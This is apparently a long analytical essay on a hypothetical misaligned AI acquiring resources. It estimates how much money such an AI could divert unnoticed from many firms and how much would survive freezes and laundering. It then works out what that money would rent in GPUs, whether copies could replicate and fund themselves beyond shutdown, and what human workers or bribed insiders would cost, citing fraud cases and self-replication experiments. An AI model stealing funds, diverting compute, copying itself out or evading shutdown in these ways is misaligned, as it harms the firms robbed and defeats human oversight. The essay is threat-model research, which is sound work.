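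If each copy of the AI acts alone, investigators will find no messages between copies and perhaps no common recipient, so the cases may look unrelated for longer. But the copies also can't warn one another, so after one firm discovers a theft, the copies elsewhere would go on taking money and producing more evidence.

### Small charges on a million cards

People have already tried taking tiny sums from a huge number of victims. The *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), a court filing by the US consumer protection agency, alleges that an international group had charged more than 1.3 million credit and debit cards without permission since at least 2006. The group generally charged each card only once, for between 20 cents and $10. The charges totaled more than $10 million over about four years. The case is known as API Trade, after one of the 16 companies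 the agency sued.

Most cardholders either didn't notice the charge or didn't think it worth contesting, according to the FTC. Just over 1,000 complained to the agency, or about one in 1,300. There were so many victims that even this rate produced enough complaints naming the same fake merchants to reveal a pattern. But stopping the charges took much longer. The Boston Globe's website carried an article about the mysterious charges in January 2009, more than a year before the agency went to court. The organisers were still unknown when a judge froze the companies' assets until trial.

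The case supports the idea that very small thefts are disproportionately safe, but it also shows how little they bring in. The average charge was less than $8, so 500 victims would have yielded less than $4,000, and reaching $52 million would have taken nearly seven million victims. Companies are also harder targets than cardholders because their staff routinely check payments.

### North Korean workers at hundreds of firms

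North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to get remote jobs under false identities and earn money for its government. These workers resemble one AI at many firms more closely than the card scheme does, because they serve a common purpose from inside the companies that pay them.

Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept company laptops in her home so that workers overseas would appear to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million from 309 US businesses and two international ones, or about $55,000 per firm, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). A judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison.

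The average per company was similar in other cases. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that took more than $5 million from over 100 companies, or roughly $50,000 each. The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports a case, announced by US authorities in October 2026, that involved more than 70 companies and about $3 million, or roughly $43,000 each.

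Official estimates for the whole programme are much higher. A sanctions monitoring team from 11 countries put the workers' 2024 earnings at $350 million to $800 million, according to IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024*. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives nearly $800 million for the same year. The monitoring team estimated that a worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). At those wages, it would take about 3,000 to 19,000 workers to earn the yearly totals, which is consistent with reports of thousands.

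These sums are far larger than $52 million, but most of the money was probably pay for work the employers wanted. A manager who receives working software has little reason to question the programmer's salary, whereas a company gets nothing in return for money an AI diverts. The programme shows that one organisation can draw money from hundreds of firms for years, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could steal similar sums unnoticed.

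The Chapman case also shows how one discovery can lead to many others. FBI agents searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, each stored with a note naming the company and false identity it was used for. Seven months later, prosecutors charged her over a scheme that affected more than 300 firms. They said it had brought in at least $6.8 million, well under half the later figure. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024) adds that a customer of Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian charged in a separate case, had asked for a laptop to be sent from one of his sites to Chapman's, which linked the two operations.

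Even so, the arrests didn't end the programme. Fortune (2026) reported that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, found that the scheme's attacks doubled in 2025. North Korea can replace an arrested helper, and the workers who relied on that helper can apply for new jobs. A developer, by contrast, can shut down every copy of an AI that runs on its servers. The problem would continue only if some copies were already running elsewhere, or if the developer replaced them with a model that had the same flaw.

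## How much of the diverted money would be usable

An AI with access to a firm's books can quickly enter a false $50,000 advertising expense, but the entry alone provides no money to spend. The Macy's employee who hid delivery expenses apparently diverted no cash. To profit from a false entry, a thief also needs a matching payment, a recipient who can accept it, and a way to spend the money received. Losses at these steps determine the last factor in the formula, the share that survives conversion.

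### Who would hold the money

The law doesn't recognise an AI as someone who can own property or sign a contract, so an AI can't open a bank account or own a company in its own name. Banks must also identify their customers. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, call banks a "chokepoint", because banks and governments can monitor and halt payments and freeze accounts. An AI that wanted a balance of its own would normally need a cryptocurrency wallet, or a person or company to hold the money for it.

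A person who holds the money for the AI can keep it. The AI couldn't sue to get it back, and the person could report the AI at any time.

Companies can let AI agents spend money without letting them hold any. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents may need only permission to spend, while the company keeps its cash in one place. An agent with only that permission could misspend the company's money but couldn't build up savings.

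Large sums are hard to handle, even for professional criminals. Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) describes two US cases against the same man. Prosecutors allege that 150 companies and 170 bank accounts were used for about $20 million in drug proceeds in one case, and more than 100 companies for at least $77 million in the other. At those ratios, $50 million would take between 65 and 375 companies. People would have to set up each company, and each would leave records. Those people would also be taking a serious risk. The median loss in US money-laundering cases that ended in a sentence has risen to $526,000, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *US Treasury warns ML-linked criminals are increasing dirty money hauls* (2026). A helper who handled 1% of the $50 million would handle $500,000, which is close to that median.

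### What wallets and agent payments change

A cryptocurrency wallet holds the keys to a balance on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. An AI can create a wallet without identifying itself to a bank. Nobody can normally reverse a payment from the wallet, and the ledger lists addresses instead of names. Marino and Juels argue that these properties would make harm by AI agents harder to detect and undo, and they would treat access to cryptocurrency itself as a dangerous capability.

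Most companies keep their money in banks. To move it into a cryptocurrency wallet, an AI would have to use an exchange or a similar business, which usually checks identities. It might have to use another to buy from someone who accepts only ordinary money. Marino and Juels accept that authorities can exert control at these points, although they note that some exchanges enforce the rules poorly. They also acknowledge that investigators can sometimes trace payments on a public ledger, and that issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them. Their position paper doesn't measure how often these controls fail.

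Irreversible payments are a risk for the AI too. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000. A misaligned AI could lose the money it had diverted in the same ways, and it couldn't ask a bank to reverse the payment.

Diverted money would be easier to use if the firm already gives its agent a wallet. An open standard called x402 lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, so a payment can go from the firm's balance to a seller without passing through an exchange. The stablecoin's issuer could still freeze the coins if someone reported the theft in time.

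The systems that record agents' payments also have gaps. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one but not buy it. The retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider may all have accurate records, but nothing in those records connects the charge to the instruction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show which limits the user approved, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The US standards agency NIST is studying how agents could prove their authority, but its proposed first effort covers only agents that operate inside organisations. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of their actions, but wouldn't expressly require evidence linking different companies' systems.

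These gaps would mainly help a misaligned AI by slowing down disputes, because a firm that can't tell whether its agent had permission may take longer to recognise a theft or get its money back. The AI would still need somewhere to keep the money.

### What freezing and fees take away

The FBI has a rapid process for freezing fraudulent transfers. In 2025 it handled 3,574 cases of transfers to US accounts, worth $833 million, of which $507 million (61%) was frozen, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Security Point Break (2026) puts the total for all cases at $679 million frozen out of $1.16 billion, or 58%. These figures imply a rate of about 53% for the remaining cases, which were presumably international.

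These rates cover only cases that victims reported and that met the FBI's criteria. The FBI counted $3 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Even if all the frozen money had come from that type of fraud, it would be only 23% of those losses. The frozen money equals about 3% of the $21 billion in losses that Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports for all cyber-enabled crime.

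Investigators wouldn't try to freeze stolen money until someone noticed it was missing, so an AI that stole quietly should lose much less to freezes. If it took the same amount every month for a year before anyone noticed, and investigators could then freeze only the last month's payments, they would recover about 8% of the total. Older payments may well be out of reach, at least when professional launderers handle them. According to Coin360, the blockchain security company CertiK said that North Korean hackers laundered 86% of the funds from one major theft within a month. An AI without such help would probably be slower, and investigators could still seize anything it had saved instead of spending.

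Laundering fees can be low. Chinese money laundering networks charged Mexican cartels 0.5% to 2%, compared with 5% to 10% or more for traditional methods, according to an indictment quoted in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks*. At those rates, laundering $50 million would cost $250,000 to $1 million through the networks, compared with $2.5 million to $5 million or more by traditional methods. The Congressional Research Service notes that some networks promise to pay the client if the police seize the money.

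An AI couldn't count on these prices, because they are for cartel cash and the networks have other customers who want those dollars. Cartels also bring repeat business and can punish a launderer who cheats them. An AI would have much less to threaten a helper with, so the helper might do best by keeping all the money. Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that pay out automatically once a condition is met, could reduce this problem, and Marino and Juels worry that these contracts would help agents attract collaborators. But a smart contract must be able to check that the condition has been met, and it can't make someone hand over dollars from a bank account.

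### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) describes it as the biggest theft of its kind. The FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The amount stolen was about 126 times the $50 million in the example.

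A theft as large as the $6.36 billion hack of Binance is impossible to miss. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the stablecoin issuer Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and another issuer, Circle, froze $823 million three minutes later. Together they froze 28% of the stolen money. The hackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

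By November 23, more than $2.9 billion, or about 46% of the total, had been frozen, seized or returned with US help, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics company Elliptic that, on November 22, $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. If none of that was among the frozen money, only about $1.1 billion, or 17% of the total, had moved elsewhere in the first three and a half weeks, though that is still more than 20 times the $50 million.

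Money that a thief loses doesn't always return to the owner. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) explains that stablecoin issuers can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to Binance, and that Binance would recover about $2.4 billion this way. Roughly $600 million more was frozen in other ways, and some of it may become inaccessible to both Binance and the thief. A victim's recovery rate can therefore understate how much the thief lost.

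North Korea was also much better placed than an AI to attempt a theft that would be noticed. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hackers, said that the group TraderTraitor immediately passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so it loses little when investigators name it as the culprit. If they identified an AI as the thief, its developer could shut it down while most of the money was still in wallets.

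### What would survive from $50 million

An AI that took $50,000 a year from each of 500 firms would have diverted $50 million after two years. At least one firm would almost certainly discover a theft in that time, so the example assumes that nobody connects the cases. The share that survives can be estimated as

(1 − share frozen or recovered) × (1 − share of the rest that intermediaries keep)

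| Estimate | Frozen or recovered | Kept by intermediaries, out of the rest | Surviving share | Usable sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 50% | 20% | $10 million |
| Middle | 20% | 25% | 60% | $30 million |
| High | 0% | 10% | 90% | $45 million |

The low estimate uses roughly the FBI's rate for cases that victims report quickly. The middle estimate is close to the 23% rate for business email compromise. That is probably too high for a theft that goes unnoticed for months, but it allows for payments that banks block or recall. The high estimate assumes that nobody freezes any of the money and that the AI pays a traditional launderer's fee. The 25% and 50% fees for intermediaries are guesses, because the published fees are for human criminals.

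These shares are averages, and a single theft could turn out very differently. If the AI relied on one human partner, it might get nearly all the money or none. Using many partners would even out the results, but any of them could go to the police.

How much of the money the AI could use also depends on how quickly it spends. An AI that diverted $25 million a year and spent it every month would never hold much more than $2 million for investigators to seize. If it saved for two years to make one large purchase, it could lose all $50 million just before the purchase.

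All three estimates apply only if the AI has found some way to receive the money. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers and has no partner outside the firm would get no cash. For an AI that does have a partner, the share of the money that survives conversion is less uncertain than the amount it can take. The high estimate of that share is 4.5 times the low one, while the high estimate of what could leave a mid-sized firm is 100 times the low one.

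### When the firm pays the bill itself

An AI can avoid nearly all these losses if the firm pays for something the AI can use directly (payment in kind). For example, the firm might pay its usual cloud provider for computing, and the AI might use part of that computing for its own ends. The money goes to a legitimate supplier the firm already uses, so there is no new recipient to check and no launderer to pay. An AI that diverted 2% of a $1 million cloud budget would get $20,000 worth of computing at the firm's own rates. The same sum in cash would be worth $12,000 at the middle surviving share (60%).

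ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, used computing power that its developers were already paying for. Mining can turn computing power into money, but an AI short of computing power would need to do the reverse.

Services can work the same way. A firm might pay a contractor for research that the AI had ordered for its own purposes. The contractor would pass every identity check and might not know anything was wrong. But someone at the firm could ask what the research was for, and the contractor would answer honestly.

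Payment in kind is also much less flexible than cash, because the AI can get only what the firm's suppliers sell. If it took the $50 million this way, it would have about $4,200 worth of computing a month on each of 500 firms' accounts. That might suit an AI that wanted to do some extra work where it was already running. It would be far less useful for keeping a copy running outside human control, because the copy would depend on an account that the firm could close as soon as it noticed.

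## What the money would buy in computing

A single division turns a sum of money into a number of rented processors:

**processors rented for a year = sum ÷ (price per GPU-hour × 8,760)**

At $2.50 an hour, one processor costs $21,900 for a year of 8,760 hours. For a year, $1 million would rent about 46 processors, and $52 million, the ACFE's median loss taken from each of 500 firms, would rent about 2,370. What the AI could do with them depends on how many processors it needs to run one copy of itself and whether anyone would keep renting to it.

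### Rental prices in late 2026

The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre processor that Nvidia released in 2022. It rented for about $2.95 an hour in the week to November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Newer Nvidia processors rented for more, at $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The B300 costs about 3.7 times as much as the H100 but can hold 3.6 times as much of a model, because it has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory to the H100's 80, so the price per gigabyte is about the same.

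Some buyers pay much more than others to rent an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual deals put the price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An AI trying to avoid attention would be badly placed to negotiate, and might pay the advertised price, which was 29% higher. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prices from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon's cloud charges $5.97 for H100s in prepaid blocks, according to the same comparison.

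Prices also change quickly. In the month to September 7, the H100's rental price on Ornn, a trading platform for computing, rose from $2.69 to $3.28, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Later in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

For part of 2026, money wasn't enough to get a processor at short notice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that capacity without a contract had sold out for every type of processor. Yet the average price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March. A newcomer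 may therefore not be able to rent at a quoted price. Longer contracts tend to be cheaper, but they typically require customers to pay 25% in advance, and an AI could lose that money if the provider cut it off.

At $2.95 an hour, an H100 costs about $25,800 a year. The table applies this price, and Amazon's, to the earlier estimates of what an AI could divert. Every row except the last assumes that 60% of the money remains after conversion.

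| Source of the money | Usable sum per year | H100s at $2.95 | H100s at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mid-sized firm, low estimate | $3,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| One mid-sized firm, middle estimate | $30,000 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| One very large firm, middle estimate | $120,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 500 mid-sized firms, middle estimate | $15 million | 580 | 287 |
| 500 firms at the ACFE's median loss, with nothing lost in conversion | $52 million | 2,012 | 994 |

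The $3,000 in the first row would rent one H100 for about six weeks.

### How many processors one copy needs

To run a model, the processors need at least enough memory to hold its weights, with some room left for the text it is processing. Each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) usually takes one or two bytes, or half a byte in a heavily compressed version.

Anyone can download an open-weight model. Qwen3.6-27B, a small one, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 GB at two bytes each and fit on one H100. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, is among the largest, with about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 GB and need at least 13 H100s. Since H100s usually come in servers of eight, that means renting 16.

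Leading developers don't publish the size of their best models. If one had 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, its weights would fill 10,000 GB of memory. Holding them would take 125 H100s, and running the model would take about 160 (20 servers). Compressing the weights to half a byte each would roughly halve the number of H100s.

| Model | H100s for one copy | Rent per year at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|
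| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | $26,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger Qwen model | 2 | $52,000 |
| Open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters | 16 | $413,000 |
| Invented frontier model with 10 trillion parameters | 160 | $4.1 million |

Keeping a single copy running, which is level one, is therefore cheap for a small model. The middle estimate of what an AI could divert from one mid-sized firm would pay to run Qwen3.6-27B for a year, with about $4,000 left over. The same amount would run the hypothetical frontier model for less than three days.

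Money also wouldn't be enough for a frontier model to run itself outside its developer's servers, because it would first have to copy out its weights. It could pay to use itself as an ordinary customer, but the developer could see the requests and close the account. Or it could rent processors to run an open-weight model, but that model might not share its aims.

### Experiments in self-replication

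A cheap copy is of little use to a misaligned AI if the copy is too weak to do anything. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether models that run on one or two processors can spread by themselves. They gave each model a single prompt telling it to break into another server, copy a model's weights and supporting software there, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests.

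Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%) on a single A100, the H100's predecessor, with the same 80 GB of memory. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on two H100s, succeeded in 9 of 47 (19%). Both counts exclude runs in which the model refused, as the larger model did in 77 of its 124 runs. The smaller model may not be better at the task, because the samples are small and the two models used different supporting software. But a model that needs only one processor can clearly succeed fairly often.

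In another test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the new copy spread to Finland, and the copy there spread to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. At the H100's late-2026 price, renting four processors for that long would cost about $32.

These conditions were much easier than those outside the laboratory. Each target had one simple weakness, no further defences, and a processor large enough for the copy, which most servers lack. The researchers also told the models to replicate, so the results measure ability and don't show whether a model would try this unasked.

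The larger commercial models are quickly getting better at copying a model and setting it up. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. Neither could access its own weights, so both copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The result shows how well they could set up another model, but it doesn't show that Claude could have escaped.

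RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, setting them up on new computers and persisting there. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Newer Claude models are likely to do better. RepliBench scores the steps separately, though, and a model that usually completes each of ten steps may still often fail to complete all ten in a row. The Claude result is also little help in estimating the hardware a copy would need, because Claude's size isn't public. The Qwen results are more useful here because they show a complete sequence on hardware that rents for about $26,000 a year.

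### When a copy can pay its own way

Rent is a continuing cost, so diverted funds run out unless the copy also earns something. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for an AI agent that pays for itself:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are for running the model (inference), outside tools and services, cloud servers and storage, transaction fees, and work that it wastes on failures and repeats it. An agent that meets the condition can go on indefinitely, as far as money is concerned. One that falls short can last for

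**years of operation = savings ÷ (yearly costs − yearly revenue)**

A copy of the AI with $30,000 in diverted funds and no revenue could rent one H100 for about 14 months, ignoring its other costs.

Qu and colleagues argue that self-supporting agents are a near-term possibility, but their evidence on earnings is thin. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. An H100 costs $496 a week, so an agent that ran on one would have lost money. If it earned $200 every week, its $30,000 would last about 23 months instead of 14. Those earnings come to $1.19 an hour, slightly more than the $1 an hour that a cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, costs to run in some configurations, according to the paper. Small differences in price or reliability can therefore decide whether such an agent survives.

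The paper also mentions the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, of which leading agents completed only 2.5% to an acceptable standard. That result dates from 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. An AI that could do a skilled freelancer's work would easily earn more than $496 a week, if it could find clients and get paid.

An agent that meets the condition still depends on its host. As long as it runs on one provider's machines, or through an account tied to someone's identity, the provider can stop it by shutting down the machine, however much money it has. Qu and colleagues call this the "choke point" of a self-funded agent. To escape it, the agent would have to start new copies faster than hosts and authorities removed them.

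Suppose an AI keeps ten copies running, each on one H100, and hosts shut each copy down after three months on average. It would have to replace about 3.3 copies a month. If it paid rent a month in advance and shutdowns came halfway through the month on average, each shutdown would waste about $1,100. That adds up to about $3,600 a month, on top of $21,500 in normal rent. An AI that could afford ten copies could probably afford this too. Finding 40 willing hosts a year would be harder, and a host that became suspicious might warn others.

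If all ten copies drew on one wallet, freezing it would stop them all once their rent ran out, unlike shutting down a single machine. Separate wallets would avoid that, but a copy that ran short could then fail while the others still had money.

### Thousands of copies

The cost of level two depends on how many agents can share a processor. If 5,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B each had its own H100, the rent would be about $129 million a year, more than eight times the $15 million a year that 500 mid-sized firms might yield. But one set of weights can serve several agents at once. If ten agents shared each processor, 5,000 agents would need 500 H100s and cost about $12.9 million a year. Ten is a guess, and agents that work with very long texts would each need more memory, so fewer could share a processor.

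Sharing matters even more for large models. Suppose the invented frontier model ran on 20 servers, joined by an ordinary data-centre connection that carries one gigabyte a second. For each token (a word or piece of a word) processed, one server might have to send about 32 kilobytes to the next, so the connection could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. If the system managed half that rate and each agent used 50 tokens a second, the servers' 160 processors could run 300 agents. The $15 million would pay for three such sets, or 900 agents. Running 5,000 agents would take 17 sets and about $70 million a year.

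Nine hundred agents working day and night would put in as many hours as about 3,800 people working 40-hour weeks. If the agents were as capable as skilled staff, they would amount to a substantial organisation, which is probably the strongest reason to think that small diversions could buy real power. But this depends on 500 thefts continuing without anyone linking them, on 60% of the money surviving, and on the AI having got its weights off the developer's servers.

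If the AI diverted computing instead of money, the computing would stay in each firm's own account. At each of the 500 firms, $50,000 a year would cover about two H100s, enough to run one copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B but far too few to run the invented frontier model.

### The budgets of leading developers

Level three, matching a leading AI company, would take far more money than this. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. That would rent about 271,000 H100s for a year at $2.95 an hour each, while the $15 million would rent 580. An AI would have to divert funds from about 233,000 mid-sized firms to collect $7 billion a year, at $30,000 of usable money per firm.

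Training one new model costs less than running a company, but far more than the AI could expect to have. Epoch AI also found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, a trend that would take it past $1 billion by 2027. To get $1 billion, the AI would have to divert the same amount as before from each of about 33,000 firms. Even if each firm had a 0.1% chance of discovering the theft within a year, about 33 would discover it. Both of Epoch's figures are old for such a fast-growing industry, so the gap in late 2026 is probably wider.

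Frontier training also needs thousands of processors in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections between them. Five hundred small cloud accounts don't provide that, whatever their total value.

A rogue AI could skip training by using an existing model, and level two assumes that it does. It would then fall behind as developers released better models. To catch up, it would have to steal new weights, wait for open-weight models to improve, or find the money to train its own.

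### Whether sellers could refuse the money

AI safety researchers disagree about how easy it would be to stop a rogue AI from buying computing. Those who think it would be fairly easy point out that an AI could steal money in thousands of places but would have to spend it with someone who owns processors. Large cloud companies have commercial and legal reasons to know who their customers are, and governments could require the rest to check. With more agents, the AI could get more work done, but they would leave more traces and give people more chances to find and close the accounts.

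On the other side, many small companies and marketplaces rent out processors, and some have let customers rent several eight-H100 servers without proving who they were. Nobody keeps track of all the processors that companies and individuals own. Smaller models can also run on gaming cards. On December 3, 2026, a price-comparison page, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, listed eight RTX 4090 cards with a total of 384 GB of memory for $3.74 an hour. Renting them for a year at that rate would cost about $33,000, roughly a quarter of the price of five H100s with about the same memory. If some countries imposed strict checks, sellers elsewhere could take the business. A surplus like the one that The Information described also gives providers with empty servers less reason to turn customers away.

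People who expect rogue copies to be hard to eliminate can still accept that those copies would be unable to get most of the world's computing hardware, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Ten copies of a small model need ten processors, which could be almost anywhere, and blocking every purchase of that size would mean supervising a very large market. The hypothetical frontier model needs 20 well-connected servers for each set, and far fewer companies can supply those. A rival to a leading developer would need hundreds of thousands of processors, and no seller could provide that many without knowing a great deal about the buyer.

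Even imperfect identity checks would make computing more expensive for an AI than its listed price and raise the risk of exposure. In RepliBench's first published results, from 2025, models could rent and set up cloud computing but struggled to pass such checks. Better models may pass them or find a person to do it for them, but any human partner brings costs and risks.

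## What the money would buy in human help and political influence

An AI would have to pay or persuade people to do things that rented processors can't, such as deliver a parcel, sign a lease or vote in a legislature. On the middle estimates so far, it would have about $30,000 a year to spend if it diverted money from one mid-sized firm, or $15 million a year if it did so from 500. The $30,000 would buy plenty of casual labour, and the $15 million could pay a real staff. But even $15 million is modest by the standards of American politics, where people often spend far more without getting the result they want.

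### What ordinary help costs

The cheapest human help is a small task done by a stranger. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 public listings on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. At $25 a task, $30,000 would pay for 1,200 tasks, such as photographing a shop front or collecting a package.

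Work that takes judgement costs more. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), another study of the same website, paid three people an average of $37 an hour to read and classify listings. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to help train AI models. The $30,000 would buy about 810 hours at the first rate and 75 hours at the second.

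US private employers spent about $45 on wages and benefits for each hour worked in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, a standing staff of 100 people working 2,000 hours each would cost $9 million a year, before rent or equipment. Remote workers in poorer countries would cost less. At $3,500 a month, the bottom of the range that sanctions monitors gave for North Korea's IT workers, 100 programmers would cost $4.2 million a year.

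The $15 million could therefore support about 167 people at the US average. If the AI spent the money on processors instead, it could run about 900 agents of the invented frontier model day and night, at roughly $1.90 per agent per hour. The AI would have little reason to hire people for jobs it could do itself, so it would hire them for work that requires a body, a legal identity or access that software lacks.

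### AI agents as employers

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. By early December, it was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. These figures count people who want to be hired. Its home page doesn't list the number of completed tasks, and two independent audits suggest that workers far outnumber the available tasks.

Mehta and Deshkumar collected their 303 listings on February 20. Of these, 99 came through software channels and the rest through the ordinary website. AI agents may have posted those 99, but a person can use the same channels. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of these had no worker on record. As a test, one of the researchers did a small social media task, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also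 earned nothing.

The market was bigger by May 31, when YeckehZaare's searches returned 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. After YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other entries that weren't tasks, 779 remained. Of these, 72 were labelled as requests from an agent or bot, and they appeared under only 20 names. The labels come from users or the platform, so they don't prove that an AI was acting on its own. Two rival markets had one listing between them in May and four in August.

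Both audits studied advertisements, and neither establishes how many people AIs have hired and paid. The only verified evidence of AI demand on these platforms is about a hundred listings, at any one time, that AIs may have posted. These listings show that the service exists, but not that an AI could rely on it for anything important.

The best-documented cases of AI agents hiring people happened with a company's full knowledge. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. At a café, another of the company's agents advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Agents can evidently recruit workers, but Andon Labs is the legal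 employer of the shop workers and guarantees their pay.

An AI would have trouble managing without such a company, since it can't sign contracts itself. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary on RentAHuman, nobody wrote contract or labour law with AI employers in mind. A worker the AI didn't pay would have nobody obvious to sue.

The AI would also have to check the work. Nearly half of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks required people to do something in the physical world, 37% called for photographs and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. Such evidence makes cheating harder, but it also gives the platform a record of who did what and for which account.

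An AI may also struggle to manage many people at once. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs purchasing agent, in mid-2026, dozens of simultaneous requests caused it to lose track of several orders and record purchases it hadn't made. Newer models probably cope better, but a staff of 100 would ask many more questions than 25 journalists, and would do so every working day.

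### Unwitting workers and knowing insiders

Most people who did small jobs for a rogue AI wouldn't know they were working for one. In February, 300 of the 303 RentAHuman listings described the requester as human, including all 99 that came through software channels. A worker who believes this charges the market rate and takes no special risk. However, the AI can ask such a worker only for things that look innocent, and a stranger hired for a $25 task has no more access to a bank or a data centre than any other member of the public.

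An insider who knowingly betrays an employer can provide much more, such as confidential files or a signature on an approval. They also risk prison, so their help ought to be expensive. In some cases it wasn't. US prosecutors documented these payments:

| Insider | Position | Years | Known payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinchao Wei | US Navy sailor | 2022–23 | More than $12,000 |
| Wenheng Zhao | US Navy petty officer | 2021–23 | About $15,000 |
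| Ronald Pelton | Former analyst at the National Security Agency | 1980–83 | $35,000 |
| Korbein Schultz | US Army intelligence analyst | 2022–24 | About $42,000 |
| Ahmad Abouammo | Manager at Twitter | 2014–15 | $200,000 and a luxury watch |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI agent | 1979–2001 | More than $600,000 in cash and diamonds |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer | 1985–94 | About $2.5 million |

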